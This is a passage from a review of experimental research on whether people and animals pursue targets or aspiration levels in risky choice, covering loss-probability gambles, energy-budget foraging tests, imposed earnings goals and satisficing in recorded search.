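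Other researchers tested theories that already did so. *The role of aspiration level in risky choice* (Lopes and Oden, 1999) compared prospect theory with Lopes's theory, which treats the chance of reaching an aspiration level as a separate criterion. Zeisberger lists the results among the evidence that people pay attention to the chance of losing. *The safety first expected utility model* (Levy and Levy, 2009) tested Roy's rule of minimizing the chance of disaster. It found choices that contradicted both risk aversion and prospect theory and that loss aversion could not explain. According to Zeisberger, the pattern held for real stakes of up to 1,500 dollars and among professionals such as mutual fund managers and financial analysts, so small payments and inexperienced students do not account for it.

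However, safety first could not explain people's choices by itself, so Levy and Levy proposed a weighted average of the safety-first criterion and expected utility. This has the same form as Diecidue and van de Ven's model, so the size of the gains and losses still matters.

### A better gamble that usually loses

Many of these experiments used complicated gambles. Choosing between two gambles with five outcomes each means considering 20 numbers, and people may look at the chance of losing just to make the task manageable. Zeisberger therefore built simpler pairs, in which each gamble has four equally likely outcomes. One gamble, called LOW because it has a low chance of losing (25%), pays −45, 0.50, 1 or 52 euros. The other, called HIGH, has a 75% chance of losing and pays −40, −1, −0.50 or 56 euros.

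HIGH is better by the usual measures. It pays 3.63 euros on average against 2.13 for LOW, and its standard deviation is slightly lower, at 34.22 euros against 34.32. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters also gives it a higher value. Nobody with a concave utility function should choose LOW. HIGH has the better worst outcome, and its two worst outcomes add up to −41 euros against −44.50 for LOW, its three worst to −41.50 against −43.50, and all four to 14.50 against 8.50. Every concave utility function ranks a gamble higher when it is ahead on all four of these comparisons.

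Zeisberger offered this choice to 141 students, and 68.8% chose LOW. Each student started with 50 euros, and one in twenty received the actual result of a choice.

The preference for avoiding losses need not be very strong to produce this result. LOW pays 1.50 euros less on average but raises the chance of a gain by 50 percentage points. A person who otherwise values every euro equally will choose it if finishing with a gain instead of a loss is worth more than 3 euros to them. The choice is equally consistent with people who give up a little money to avoid a loss and people who care only about avoiding one.

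Each student also made two further choices, in which both gambles had the same chance of losing.

| Task | LOW pays (euros) | HIGH pays (euros) | Chance of losing | Chose LOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −45, 0.50, 1, 52 | −40, −1, −0.50, 56 | 25% for LOW, 75% for HIGH | 68.8% |
| 2 | −45, −1, −0.50, 52 | −40, −2, −6, 56 | 75% for both | 41.8% |
| 3 | −45, 2, 6, 52 | −40, 0.50, 1, 56 | 25% for both | 51.1% |

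The three tasks differ only in their small outcomes. LOW's small outcomes add up to 3 euros more than HIGH's in Task 1, and to 6.50 euros more in Tasks 2 and 3. If students had chosen LOW for the size of its small outcomes, more of them should have chosen it in Tasks 2 and 3 than in Task 1. Fewer did, which suggests that the signs of those outcomes mattered.

### Repeated choices and investments

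People often choose differently when they face the same gamble many times, usually shifting toward the option with the higher average. Zeisberger had 47 students choose between a LOW and a HIGH gamble 50 times, with outcomes between −1.30 and 1.60 euros. They chose LOW 74.3% of the time in the first ten rounds and 72.9% in the last ten. Another 54 students had to learn the outcomes from experience. Their share of LOW choices rose from 53.0% to 61.8%, just short of conventional statistical significance.

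The effect was small when people could divide their money. In an experiment with 63 students, who also learned from experience, the share of their money they put in LOW rose from 49.6% in the first round to 56.9% in the last five. When people must choose one of two gambles, a slight preference can produce a large majority.

The effect was larger when each student saw only one gamble and decided how much to invest in it over 25 rounds. LOW returned −13%, 0.5%, 1% or 13%, and HIGH returned −8%, −1%, −0.5% or 16%. In the last ten rounds, students with LOW invested 67.8% of their money on average and students with HIGH invested 38.5%. When students did not know the returns at the start, both groups began by investing about 26%, and in the last ten rounds they invested 44.3% with LOW and 26.8% with HIGH.

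These investment results are harder to interpret than the single choices. Someone who invests everything for 25 rounds is at least as likely to reach any given final sum with HIGH as with LOW, including the 20 Swiss francs each student started with. A student whose target was finishing without a loss therefore had reason to prefer HIGH. The students may have cared about losing in each round, or they may have misjudged the returns. A week later, Zeisberger asked them what full investment over the 25 rounds would have produced on average. The median answers were 24.5 francs for LOW and 23.0 for HIGH, while the correct figures were 22.0 and 29.9.

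Some students may therefore have invested more in LOW because they thought it paid better. Zeisberger repeated the experiment with 64 students, showed them charts of the outcomes and told them the expected return per round. The difference in investment was still about 20 percentage points, down from 29. In an unpaid survey of 25 MBA students with similar gambles, Hersh Shefrin found that 80% chose LOW for a single round but only 56% chose it for a series of 25 rounds. Even if people have a target of not losing, an observer also has to know the period over which they apply it.

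### Can prospect theory explain the preference?

Prospect theory has several adjustable parameters, and Zeisberger checked whether other values could account for the preference for LOW. Greater loss aversion does little to explain it, because LOW has the largest loss. For the gambles in the investment experiment, the theory still predicts a preference for HIGH even if losses count ten times as much as gains. Zeisberger also tried 73 sets of parameters measured for individual people in an earlier experiment, and most of them predicted a preference for HIGH in the single choice.

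Changing the assumed probability weights has a similar problem. Giving losses more weight mainly raises the weight of the largest loss, which again makes LOW look worse. Salience theory, in which people overweight the outcomes that stand out most, also favours HIGH, because the large gain and the large loss stand out and both are better in HIGH.

A strongly curved value function does better. If the value of money is a power function, a power of about 0.65 makes the two gambles in Task 1 equally attractive, and a lower power favours LOW. Most studies, including Tversky and Kahneman's, report higher powers. A power below 1 makes the curve infinitely steep at zero, so small gains and losses have a disproportionate effect. As the power approaches zero, the curve approaches a jump at zero with flat lines on either side. Zeisberger acknowledges that very strong curvature and a jump are hard to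 distinguish.

Task 2 gives the best evidence against curvature. With a power of 0.60, prospect theory favours LOW in both Task 1 and Task 2, yet only 41.8% of the students chose LOW in Task 2. In Task 3, which Zeisberger treats as further evidence, prospect theory with the same power favours HIGH, so strong curvature also predicts that people would move away from LOW.

### Experiments that found no jump at zero

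Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven designed two experiments to detect a jump in utility at zero. If there is one, a gamble should suddenly become more valuable when one of its outcomes crosses zero. Suppose a person values each dollar equally and values coming out ahead as much as an extra 20 dollars. An even chance of winning 100 dollars or losing 1 dollar is worth a sure 39.50 to this person. If the loss becomes a gain of 1 dollar, the gamble is worth a sure 50.50. The certainty equivalent, this sure amount, rises by 11 dollars, while for a person who only counts dollars it rises by 1.

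Diecidue and colleagues varied the number of outcomes and used both round probabilities, such as 25%, and awkward ones, such as 23%. They found no support for a jump at zero in either the simple or the complex lotteries. The combined results were consistent with prospect theory.

This result deserves as much weight as Zeisberger's. A jump in a person's utility function should affect both how they value gambles and which ones they choose. If the effect appears only in choices, it probably comes from the way people compare options, and a utility function with a jump would misdescribe it. An earlier study by Zeisberger, Langer and Weber (2012) also found evidence against the idea. It tested whether people invest less when they see their results more often because they are loss averse or because they dislike frequent losses, and found more evidence for prospect theory. Zeisberger cautions that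 the study varied how often people received feedback and could change their investments, which makes it hard to compare with the later experiments.

### Loss aversion or the chance of winning?

In experiments on loss aversion, a preference for winning can also look like loss aversion. Suppose the options are a sure 5 shekels and an even chance of winning 15 or losing 5. Both pay 5 on average. A loss-averse person takes the sure 5, but so does a person who wants the best chance of a gain, because the gamble produces a gain only half the time. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, list this overlap among six features of experiments that make people look loss averse.

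Ert and Erev separated the two explanations by asking 72 students to choose between an even chance of winning or losing 10 shekels and an even chance of winning or losing 20. Both gambles win half the time, so the chance of winning gives no reason to prefer either, while loss aversion favours the smaller stakes. Most students (58%) chose the larger stakes. Ert and Erev then added 20 shekels to every outcome, much as Payne and colleagues had done. The choice was now between an even chance of 30 or 10 shekels and an even chance of 40 or nothing, and only 31% took the riskier gamble. This fits a wish to be sure of winning something, but ordinary risk aversion for gains would also explain it.

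Another experiment provides some evidence against a fixed target at zero. Ert and Erev offered two groups of students the choice between a sure 5 shekels and the gamble on 15 or −5. The gamble was taken by 51% of the group that saw the amounts in shekels, but only 38% of the group that saw the same amounts in agoras (100 agoras make one shekel). A stable desire to avoid losses should not depend on the unit of money. Ert and Erev suggest that large numbers lead people to simplify the problem by looking at the chances of gaining and losing.

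On that view, people attend to the chance of losing partly because of how the task is presented. But large numbers can't be the whole explanation, since Zeisberger's students preferred LOW about three-quarters of the time when the amounts were below 2 euros.

The wording of the choice also matters. When Ert and Erev asked students whether they wanted to play a gamble with equal chances of winning or losing 1,000 agoras, 32% said yes. When they presented the same gamble as a choice against a sure zero, 49% took it. Refusing the gamble rules out both a loss and a gain, so a person who cares equally about avoiding losses and achieving gains has no clear reason to refuse in either version. The difference must come from something else, such as a preference for leaving things as they are.

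### Choices, valuations and complexity

The main positive and negative results may differ because the participants had different tasks. The students in Zeisberger's experiments chose between gambles or decided how much to invest, while Diecidue and colleagues asked for certainty equivalents. Seeing two gambles side by side makes it easy to compare, for example, which one loses less often. Naming a sure sum of money may direct attention to the amounts.

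Zeisberger's investment experiment is a partial test of this explanation, because the students saw one gamble at a time and had nothing to compare it with. They still invested far more in the gamble that seldom lost money. But they also made mistakes about the returns, which weakens this evidence.

The jump may also be too small to detect in valuations. A jump worth slightly more than 3 euros is enough to make someone choose LOW over HIGH. If one outcome with a 25% chance crosses zero, the same jump raises a gamble's certainty equivalent by only about 75 cents. People's valuations of gambles with outcomes around 50 euros could easily vary by more than that from one question to the next. Both results could then be correct, although Zeisberger did not estimate how large the jump was.

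Complexity is a less promising explanation for the disagreement. In *An overall probability of winning heuristic for complex risky decisions*, Venkatraman, Payne and Huettel (2014) report three studies, some of which tracked eye movements. They found that people often choose the gamble with the highest overall chance of winning when there are many possible gains and losses, though use of this shortcut varied by person and context. But the effect appeared in Zeisberger's simpler lotteries and not in Diecidue and colleagues' complex ones, the reverse of what we would expect if complexity produced it. Zeisberger's gambles are still not very simple, since each choice involves eight different amounts, and complexity may strengthen an effect that has another cause.

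No one seems to have settled the disagreement since. The economics index IDEAS lists several papers from 2023 to 2025 that cite *It is Whether You Win or Lose*, but none appears from its title to be a direct replication. Georgalos and Nabil tested models of complexity aversion in 2023, Bolenz and Pachur compared the strategies of older and younger adults in 2024, and Neszveda applied the aspiration-level model to stock returns in 2025. A useful next step would be to have the same people both choose between Zeisberger's gambles and value them.

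### Different people and different targets

In nearly all these experiments, the experimenter controls the outcomes and probabilities but has to guess the participant's target. Zero is a natural guess when the instructions describe outcomes as gains and losses, but a participant may hope to take home enough for a meal, or to do better than the fixed fee. Finding no jump at zero therefore does not show that people have no target. Diecidue and colleagues say their own results could come from a population with different aspiration levels.

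Pooling data from people with different targets hides the jumps in their utility functions. Imagine ten people who each care only about reaching a known sum, with targets of 10 dollars, 20 dollars and so on up to 100. Each person's utility function has a single jump, but the average of the ten rises by only a tenth of that jump at each target and looks almost like a straight line. The group resembles one risk-neutral person with an uncertain target, even though no member fits that description. To find the jumps, researchers need enough choices from each person to analyse each person separately.

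People also differ in whether they respond to a target. Schneider, in *Risk Preference and Aspiration Level*, measured how 89 people ranked six lotteries under different prize rules. Under one rule, everyone whose three preferred lotteries paid an average of at least $80 received $2. Under another, only the two people with the largest winnings received prizes, of $15 and $5. Slightly more than half of the participants were more cautious under the first rule and more risk-seeking under the second than they were without prizes. The others did not respond, although anyone who wanted the prize had a reason to. A group average would suggest a moderate response that hardly anyone showed.

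Researchers can ask people for their target instead of guessing it. In *Aspirations as reference points*, 172 people stated their personal aspiration level before making six risky choices in a row. That level was their main reference point early in the series, but their starting wealth became more important later, so an analyst who used one reference point throughout would have been wrong about some of the choices. Business surveys suggest that zero is often the wrong target for managers too. Payne and colleagues cite a survey of finance chiefs at Fortune 500 companies, who most often defined a risky investment by its chance of missing a target rate of return.

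Experimenters can also give participants a target other than zero. In *Aspirational utility and investment behavior*, Aristidou, Giga and colleagues (2025) promised to donate to a charity of the participant's choice if the participant's winnings exceeded a threshold. University students then chose between securities with the same mean and variance but different skewness (whether the unusual outcomes are large gains or large losses). For example, one security might have an 80% chance of gaining 5 dollars and a 20% chance of losing 20, while another has a 20% chance of gaining 20 dollars and an 80% chance of losing 5. Both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 dollars. A participant who needs a gain of 5 dollars has an 80% chance of getting it with the first security and a 20% chance with the second. A participant who needs 20 dollars can get it only with the second, again with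 a 20% chance.

The students' choices shifted as predicted. When the threshold was close, more of them wanted securities that offered a likely small gain and a rare large loss. When it was distant but reachable, demand rose for securities with a small chance of a large gain. The shift varied a lot between students, and Aristidou and colleagues suggest that some may have cared more about the donation than others.

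A utility function that depends only on the student's own winnings can't explain these shifts, because the threshold changed only what the charity received. But the whole donation arrives at the threshold, so a student who values it has an ordinary reason to aim for that level. The experiment shows that people take more or less risk to reach a valuable threshold when one exists. It is weaker evidence that people set thresholds for themselves when every extra dollar is equally useful.

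## Experiments that impose a need or a goal

Researchers can impose a target, for example by requiring participants to earn a certain total, and then vary it to see whether their choices change. This way, they don't have to guess what participants are aiming for. Biologists have done this with animals since about 1980, because they can measure how much food an animal needs in a day.

### The energy-budget rule

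A small bird in winter cannot feed at night, so by dusk it must have enough energy to last until morning. Suppose it needs $R$ units of food and can feed in either of two places, which yield the same amount on average but differ in how much the yield varies. The day's total is the sum of many small finds, so it is roughly normally distributed, with mean $m$ and standard deviation (or spread) $s$. The chance of getting enough is

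$$P(X \ge R) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m - R}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. This is the earlier formula for a normally distributed target, with no uncertainty about the target.

If the bird expects more than it needs, the fraction is positive and a smaller spread makes it larger. If the bird expects less than it needs, the fraction is negative, and a larger spread brings it closer to zero and so raises the chance of success. A bird on course to survive should therefore choose the steady place, and a bird on course to starve should choose the variable one. The biologist David Stephens derived this energy-budget rule in 1981. For a requirement of 10 units, the chances of survival are:

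| Average yield | Spread of 1 | Spread of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 31% |
| 12 | 98% | 69% |

Stephens's doctoral thesis, *Stochasticity in foraging theory*, extends the model to places with different average amounts of food. The bird should choose the place where $(m - R)/s$ is largest, even if it yields less food on average. A bird that needs 10 units has a 16% chance of getting them in a place with an average of 9 and a spread of 1, but a 31% chance in a place with an average of 8 and a spread of 4.

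Some psychologists cite the rule as an example of satisficing. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, reject this reading because the bird is maximizing its chance of survival. They also point out that food has an all-or-nothing value only at dusk. Suppose that at midday a bird expects to find another 4 units, with a standard deviation of 2. If it needs 10 units by dusk, its chance of survival is 16% with reserves of 4 units, 50% with 6 and 84% with 8. A researcher who measured the value of food to this bird at midday would find a smooth S-shaped curve, even though the requirement is exact. Houston and Rosenström suggest that such a threshold could explain the S-shaped utility curves that other researchers measured in monkeys drinking sugar solution.

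An animal may also have more than one target. In one of Houston and Rosenström's examples, surviving the night is worth 5 and surviving with enough energy to breed is worth 7. A steady source of food that guarantees survival but never allows breeding is worth 5. A moderately variable source that guarantees survival and allows breeding half the time is worth 6. A highly variable source that leads to breeding half the time and starvation the other half is worth 3.5. The model has been used to explain why rufous hummingbirds prefer intermediate variability.

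### Tests with animals

Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, tested the idea on four small songbirds. In the aviary, a junco needed about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight constant. After eating freely for the first 90 minutes, each bird still needed about 602 seeds. Caraco then withheld food for one, two or four hours before feeding the birds at an average of 120, 90 or 60 seeds an hour, respectively. The first schedule provided more than enough food for the day, the second about enough and the third far too little.

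In each experiment, one feeding station always gave the same number of seeds, such as four. The other gave one of two equally likely numbers whose average was the same, such as zero or eight. After 24 training trials the bird made 25 choices, and Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one station as a preference for it.

| Food supply | Preferred constant | No preference | Preferred variable |
|---|---|---|---|
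| More than enough | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| About enough | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Too little | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The birds switched as the rule predicts, but on the third schedule no choice could have got them enough food. They had four and a half hours left and would receive about 270 seeds on average. The variable station never gave more than twice its average, so they could have received at most 540 seeds, and they needed 602. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* reports Lim and colleagues' argument that an animal very far above or below its requirement should be indifferent to variability, because variability makes almost no difference to its chances of meeting that requirement. The juncos may have been following a rough rule that works in the wild, where a shortage can end before dusk, but their preference is still poor evidence that they were responding to the actual odds.

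Most later studies did not find the switch. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden in which only 10 of 35 studies found it when experimenters changed the animals' energy budgets. *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice* reports the opposite effect. Mice that had not been deprived of food or water chose a safe and a risky supply of sugar solution equally often, while hungry or thirsty mice avoided the risky one.

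Choices made after a loss are also a problem for the rule. An animal that gambles because it is short of food needs food even more after a loss, so it should keep gambling. Yet monkeys and people often abandon a variable option after a bad outcome. Houston and Rosenström caution that some failed predictions may be the experimenters' mistakes, since animals evolved in environments more complicated than a laboratory.

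Hunger can affect human risk taking too. Van Swieten and colleagues (2023), in *Gambling on an empty stomach*, found that hunger changed people's preferences for risks they had learned about from experience, but not for risks the experimenters described to them.

### Earnings requirements for people

Psychologists have recreated the bird's problem by asking people to collect points instead of food. Jarecki and Rieskamp (2020), in *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals*, used a task based on work by Pietras and colleagues. In each of 63 rounds, their 59 participants made five choices between the same two gambles and had to reach a stated number of points. The researchers then drew five rounds at random and paid participants for the ones in which they had reached the goal.

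Because people can change course during a round, the best choice depends on how many points they already have. In an example from Jarecki and Rieskamp, a person needs 14 points over two choices. The riskier gamble pays 10 points with 60% probability and 1 point otherwise. The safer one pays 7 points with 80% probability and 4 otherwise. Both pay 6.4 points on average.

The way to solve the problem is to start from the second choice. A person who already has 7 points should take the safer gamble again, which provides the other 7 points 80% of the time. A person with only 4 points needs 10 more, so only the riskier gamble can help, and it succeeds 60% of the time. Starting with the safer gamble therefore gives an overall chance of

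$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.76.$$

Starting with the riskier gamble gives only a 60% chance of reaching the goal. If the riskier gamble pays 10 points, the safer one is certain to provide the remaining 4, but if the riskier gamble pays 1 point, the goal can no longer be reached.

Participants took the riskier gamble 29% of the time when the goal was 20 points and 75% of the time when it was 40. Excluding choices where both gambles were equally good, they chose the better gamble 75% of the time.

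Participants may have used a simpler method than working backwards. Jarecki and Rieskamp tested a version of prospect theory in which the reference point is the number of points still needed divided by the number of choices left. In this version, someone who needs 12 points from three choices treats any result above 4 as a gain. Participants also made 32 separate choices, each set at some point in an imaginary round. The modified prospect theory best predicted these choices for 37 people, compared with 11 for a noisy version of the optimal strategy and 11 for random guessing. However, these choices were unpaid, and in the paid rounds the optimal strategy fitted slightly better once the researchers accounted for prospect theory's extra parameters.

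Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth (2014), in *Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making and Their Competition*, combined a similar task with brain imaging. According to Mochizuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Foraging in a non-foraging task*, participants made eight choices in a round and kept their winnings only if the total reached a target. They took more risk when they needed more per remaining choice.

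*Sex differences in risk sensitivity under positive and negative budgets* used a similar points task and found differences in how men and women responded. Men preferred the variable reward when they were on course to miss the requirement and the fixed reward when they were on course to meet it.

### When success pays

As with the charity donations in the previous section, people have an ordinary reason to aim for these targets, because reaching one earns them money. Suppose a round pays 1 dollar for success and nothing for failure, and $p$ is the chance of success. The expected payment is $p$ dollars, and the expected utility is

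$$U(0) + p\,[U(1) - U(0)].$$

Because there are only two possible payments, anyone who prefers more money to less will make $p$ as large as possible, whatever the curvature of their utility function. Risk-averse and risk-seeking people should therefore make the same choices. Jarecki and Rieskamp describe the optimal strategy as risk neutral.

Much the same is true when people keep their total only if they reach the target, as in Kolling and colleagues' task. Suppose the target is 40 points and a participant has 30 with one choice left. If they take a sure 5 points, they finish with 35 and keep nothing. If they take a gamble with a 50% chance of winning 20 points, they have a 50% chance of keeping 50. A person who values every point equally will gamble, even without a special desire to reach 40.

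These experiments show that people can recognize a threshold in a payment rule and plan for it, often quite well, but not that they value reaching a target for its own sake. An observer who recorded the points but did not know the payment rule would see people becoming more risk seeking as the goal rose, and might wrongly conclude that their attitude to money had changed.

Such targets still matter despite this objection. A tenant who will be evicted for falling 10 dollars short faces a real threshold, and predicting the tenant's behavior requires knowing that threshold. But to find out whether people also pursue targets that have no such consequences, researchers need experiments in which missing the target carries no penalty.

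### Imagined needs and assigned goals

In some experiments, researchers ask people to imagine a need. They have used these experiments to study the framing effect, in which people take more risk when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. If describing outcomes as losses makes people think they need more, stating the need explicitly should weaken the effect. Mishra and Fiddick reported in 2012 that giving people a minimum to reach removed the effect.

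Other results are less consistent. Two experiments found that need increases risk taking, but their results differ on how need interacts with framing. *Keep your budget together! Investigating determinants on risky decision-making about losses* describes an experiment by Mishra and colleagues in which people had an imaginary debt and chose between two hypothetical investment programmes. They took more risk when the safer programme could not clear the debt. The framing effect was stronger when the debt was large and disappeared when it was small. In a game by Diederich and colleagues, people also took more risk when they had to collect more points, but this increase was larger when the game was described in terms of gains, so a greater need made the framing effect smaller.

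An experimenter can also assign a goal directly. Sokolowska (2006), in *Risk Perception and Acceptance*, gave 305 students pairs of risky projects, told them what return to aim for, and asked them to say which project was riskier and to choose one. When the target return changed, their choices changed but their judgements of risk did not. For instance, a hypothetical project that returns 2% or 14% with equal chance is riskier than one that always returns 8%, whatever the target, but only the riskier project can reach 10%. This result suggests that a target affects which risks people accept without changing how risky they think the options are.

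Larrick, Heath and Wu found in 2009 that people given a specific, challenging goal took more risk than people told to do their best, both in negotiations and in choices between gambles. This fits their earlier proposal that goals act as reference points, since prospect theory predicts that people seek risk when they are below their reference point. However, participants who are given a goal may treat reaching it as the task. If so, their choices reflect the instructions and don't show that they would have adopted the same target themselves.

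Financial goals have not always had the effect the energy-budget rule predicts. In an investment game described in Yang's *Decision-Making Under Risk* (2005), students who were making gains took more risk as their wealth grew, although they should generally have needed less risk as they got closer to a goal. Their risk preference reversed only when they were very close to the goal. *The effectiveness of assigned goals in complex financial decision making* (2006) found that assigned goals affected risk taking differently in men and women.

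### Targets nobody mentioned

People sometimes behave as if they had a target when no one has given them one. Mochizuki and colleagues ran two online experiments in which people repeatedly chose between a sure 10 points and a gamble. Some gambles appeared in both good and poor sets, and the other gambles were more likely to pay off in the good sets. People accepted the shared gambles more often in the poor sets. Mochizuki and colleagues argue that people who need a certain total would do this, because a poor set makes the total harder to reach.

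They also mention the simpler explanation that a 50% chance of winning looks better alongside chances of 40% than alongside chances of 60%. One of their results also counts against the idea that people were working towards a fixed total. Anyone doing so should take account of the points already collected, but the researchers' simulation reproduced the changes in risk taking without including those points.

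Pang, Blanco and colleagues (2016), in *To not settle for small losses*, tested whether zero acts as a target even when it makes no difference to what people earn. In the first of two experiments, 47 students took part for course credit, drawing repeatedly from two decks of cards to earn points. One deck always paid 40 points more on the next draw, but choosing it lowered later payoffs from both decks. A student who kept choosing it would end up with 5 points a draw, compared with 15 for one who kept choosing the other deck. For a second group, the researchers subtracted 10 points from every payoff, which turned the 5 points into a loss of 5 and the 15 into a gain of 5.

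The subtraction didn't change which deck paid more in the long run, but the second group chose that deck 50% of the time, compared with 28% in the first group. The reason may simply be that losses make people pay attention and learn faster. In the second experiment, however, the deck that raised later payoffs was the worse choice overall, and students facing a small loss still chose it more often. They seem to have been trying to escape the loss even when this left them with fewer points. The experiments are not a pure test of risk preferences, since the payoffs depended on earlier choices.

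### Aspirations across six choices

The 172 students in *Aspirations as reference points* set their own targets, and reaching them earned no bonus. They imagined taking 100 euros to a casino and said how much they would like to have at the end. They then made six choices between three slot machines and not playing. After the experiment, the researchers drew five participants at random and paid them what they had won.

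| Option | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 45% (40 euros) | 45% (40 euros) | 0 |
| Machine B | 50% (30 euros) | 40% (30 euros) | 3 euros |
| Machine C | 60% (15 euros) | 30% (15 euros) | 4.50 euros |
| Not playing | Sure 3 euros | None | 3 euros |

Machine C has the highest average and the smallest losses. In the final choice, nobody who values every euro equally, or whose utility function is concave, should choose A or B. But a student who is 30 euros short of an aspiration can reach it only by choosing A or B.

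In the final choice, 83% of the students who had less than their original 100 euros chose A or B, compared with 64% of those between 100 euros and their aspiration and 20% of those above it. Many students therefore accepted a lower average payoff for a chance of a larger win. This pattern is consistent with people wanting to reach an aspiration, but also with prospect theory.

The comparison between the groups has a weakness because chance alone did not determine which group each student was in. The students set their own aspirations, and their totals depended partly on their earlier choices. A student who enjoys risk may both set a high aspiration and prefer machine A. Assigning aspirations at random would remove this problem but would make them less personal.

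The researchers inferred the shift from aspiration to starting wealth by comparing two of these groups. In the second, third and fourth choices, students between 100 euros and their aspiration took about as much risk as those below 100 euros, as if both groups felt they were behind. In the fifth and sixth choices, the first group took less risk than the second. The evidence for this change is fairly weak. If the two groups behaved alike, chance would produce differences at least this large about 6% of the time in the fifth choice and 4% in the sixth.

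The researchers also expected students to become more cautious once their aspiration was out of reach, since they could still protect their original 100 euros. A student with three choices left, for example, could win at most another 120. But among the students between 100 euros and their aspiration, those who could no longer reach it took more risk in the fourth and fifth choices than those who still could, though there was no clear difference in the sixth. A person who cared only about the aspiration would have been indifferent to risk once it was out of reach. The researchers suggest disappointment, anger or a lack of care as possible reasons for the extra risk-taking. The students' original ambitions could also explain it, because anyone who still had at least 100 euros and was more than 120 short must have aspired to more than 220, and such people may like risk anyway.

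Other changes also do not fit the idea that students were simply pursuing their goal. Students who had lost twice in a row took less risk than in their previous choice, although they were now further from their goal. Students who had won once became more cautious, but those who had won twice seemed to take more risk again.

A single reference point cannot easily account for people who want to reach an aspiration while protecting what they started with. Golman and Loewenstein (2012), in *Expectations and Aspirations*, propose a model with two reference points. Losses begin at what the person has or expects to have, while changes in outcome matter most around the aspiration. A person between the two can be willing to gamble for the aspiration and especially averse to falling below the starting point. The model takes both as given in risky choices, so it does not explain why one should become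 more important as the last choice approaches.

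## Records of search and gaze

The students in the casino experiment said what they hoped to win, but in most of the studies so far researchers had to infer targets from final choices. Those choices don't show what a person looked at, in what order, or when they stopped looking, so an observer often can't tell someone who accepts any option that is good enough from someone who picks the best one.

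### A threshold that looks like a ranking

Suppose a website always lists four flats in the same order: Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dale. A tenant would score them 3, 7, 5 and 9 out of ten. The tenant reads down the list and takes the first flat that scores at least 6. If none does, the tenant reads the whole list and takes the best. Some flats are unavailable on some days. The tenant takes Birch whenever it is on the list, Dale when Birch is gone, and Cedar when only Ash and Cedar are left.

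A person who reads every listing and ranks the flats Birch, Dale, Cedar, Ash makes the same choices as the tenant from all 11 possible lists of two or more flats. Yet the tenant likes Dale best, but takes Birch from all four lists that contain both. For any fixed order, we can construct a ranking that produces the same choices by putting the satisfactory options first, in the order of the list, and then the others from best to worst.

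We can easily tell the two people apart if the order changes and we know what it is each time. When the website reverses its list, the tenant takes Dale, while the person with the ranking still takes Birch. But if the order changes and nobody records it, satisficing can explain any choices, since whatever the tenant took might have been first on the list and good enough. Aguiar, Boccardi Chalela and Dean (2016), in *Satisficing and stochastic choice*, prove this and show that one further assumption makes the theory testable.

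If the website shuffles its list so that every available flat has some chance of being seen first, the tenant sometimes takes Birch and sometimes Dale when both are available, never takes Ash or Cedar when Birch or Dale is available, and always takes Cedar over Ash. An observer with enough data can therefore work out which flats are good enough without seeing any of the search. Satisficing also rules out some patterns of choice. A satisficer who takes Cedar half the time when the only alternative is Ash must find Cedar good enough, so they should sometimes take it when Birch is on the list too. Someone who never does is not satisficing.

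The observer still cannot learn whether the tenant prefers Birch or Dale. As Aguiar and colleagues point out, the same data could come from a maximizer who likes the two equally and picks between them at random. The test also does not allow for mistakes. The Boltzmann model that many preference-learning systems use gives every option some chance of being chosen, and such data fit satisficing trivially because every option can be counted as good enough.

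### Recording provisional choices

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, recorded what people would have chosen at each moment before they finished. Their main experiment had 76 students at New York University and 1,066 sets of options. Each option was an amount of money written as arithmetic in words, such as "four plus eight minus three minus two". A set had 10, 20 or 40 options, each with either three or seven operations, so finding the largest amount took effort.

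Each round started with a worthless option selected, and students could change their selection at any time. After the round, the computer revealed a randomly drawn moment within the two-minute limit, and only the option selected at that moment could earn money. This gave students a reason to keep the best option they had found so far selected at all times, and 58 of the 76 said afterwards that they had always done so.

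Satisficing predicts that people who evaluate one option at a time will switch only to larger sums, keep searching while their selection is below some threshold, and stop once it is above.

The students mostly switched upwards. For almost 70% of them, more than 90% of switches were upwards, and 68 of the 76 fitted this pattern better than 95% of simulated students who switched at random. For those 68, Caplin and colleagues estimated one threshold for each combination of set size and complexity.

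| Number of options | Threshold, 3 operations | Decisions that fit | Threshold, 7 operations | Decisions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | 90% | $6.36 | 81% |
| 20 | $11.18 | 87% | $9.95 | 78% |
| 40 | $15.54 | 82% | $10.84 | 78% |

The thresholds matched about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and about 78% when they were complicated. Stopping at random would have matched them 50% of the time. The fit is good given that the estimates assume everyone has the same threshold, though a few students' decisions matched it very poorly.

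Other explanations did worse. Students who found a large sum first stopped early, which they would not have done if they had searched for a fixed time. Caplin and colleagues also fitted a model in which students read every option but miscalculated. It predicted that students would miss the best of 40 complicated options 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time. Errors that large would also have made students switch to smaller sums more often than they did.

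The records also showed that 53% of the students searched from the top of the screen to the bottom. These students were less likely to find the best option when it was near the bottom, so an observer who saw only their final choices might have thought they disliked it.

### What a stopping threshold means

Someone who maximizes can also use a threshold, as Simon showed with his house seller. If working out one more option costs effort worth $c$ dollars, it pays to continue until the expected improvement is no larger than $c$. The students' sums came from a roughly exponential distribution with a mean of 4 dollars, so for a student who values every dollar equally the best threshold $r$ satisfies

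$$4e^{-r/4} = c.$$

If each option costs 40 cents to work out, the student should stop at about 9.20 dollars, and if it costs 80 cents, at about 6.40. More complicated sums should therefore lower the threshold, and they did. But the threshold in the formula does not depend on the number of options, whereas the students' thresholds rose with it. In a version of the experiment where only the final choice counted, the thresholds for simple sums were 10.05 dollars with 10 options and 16.38 with 40. For both to be optimal, working out a sum would have to cost 32 cents in the short list and 7 cents in the long one.

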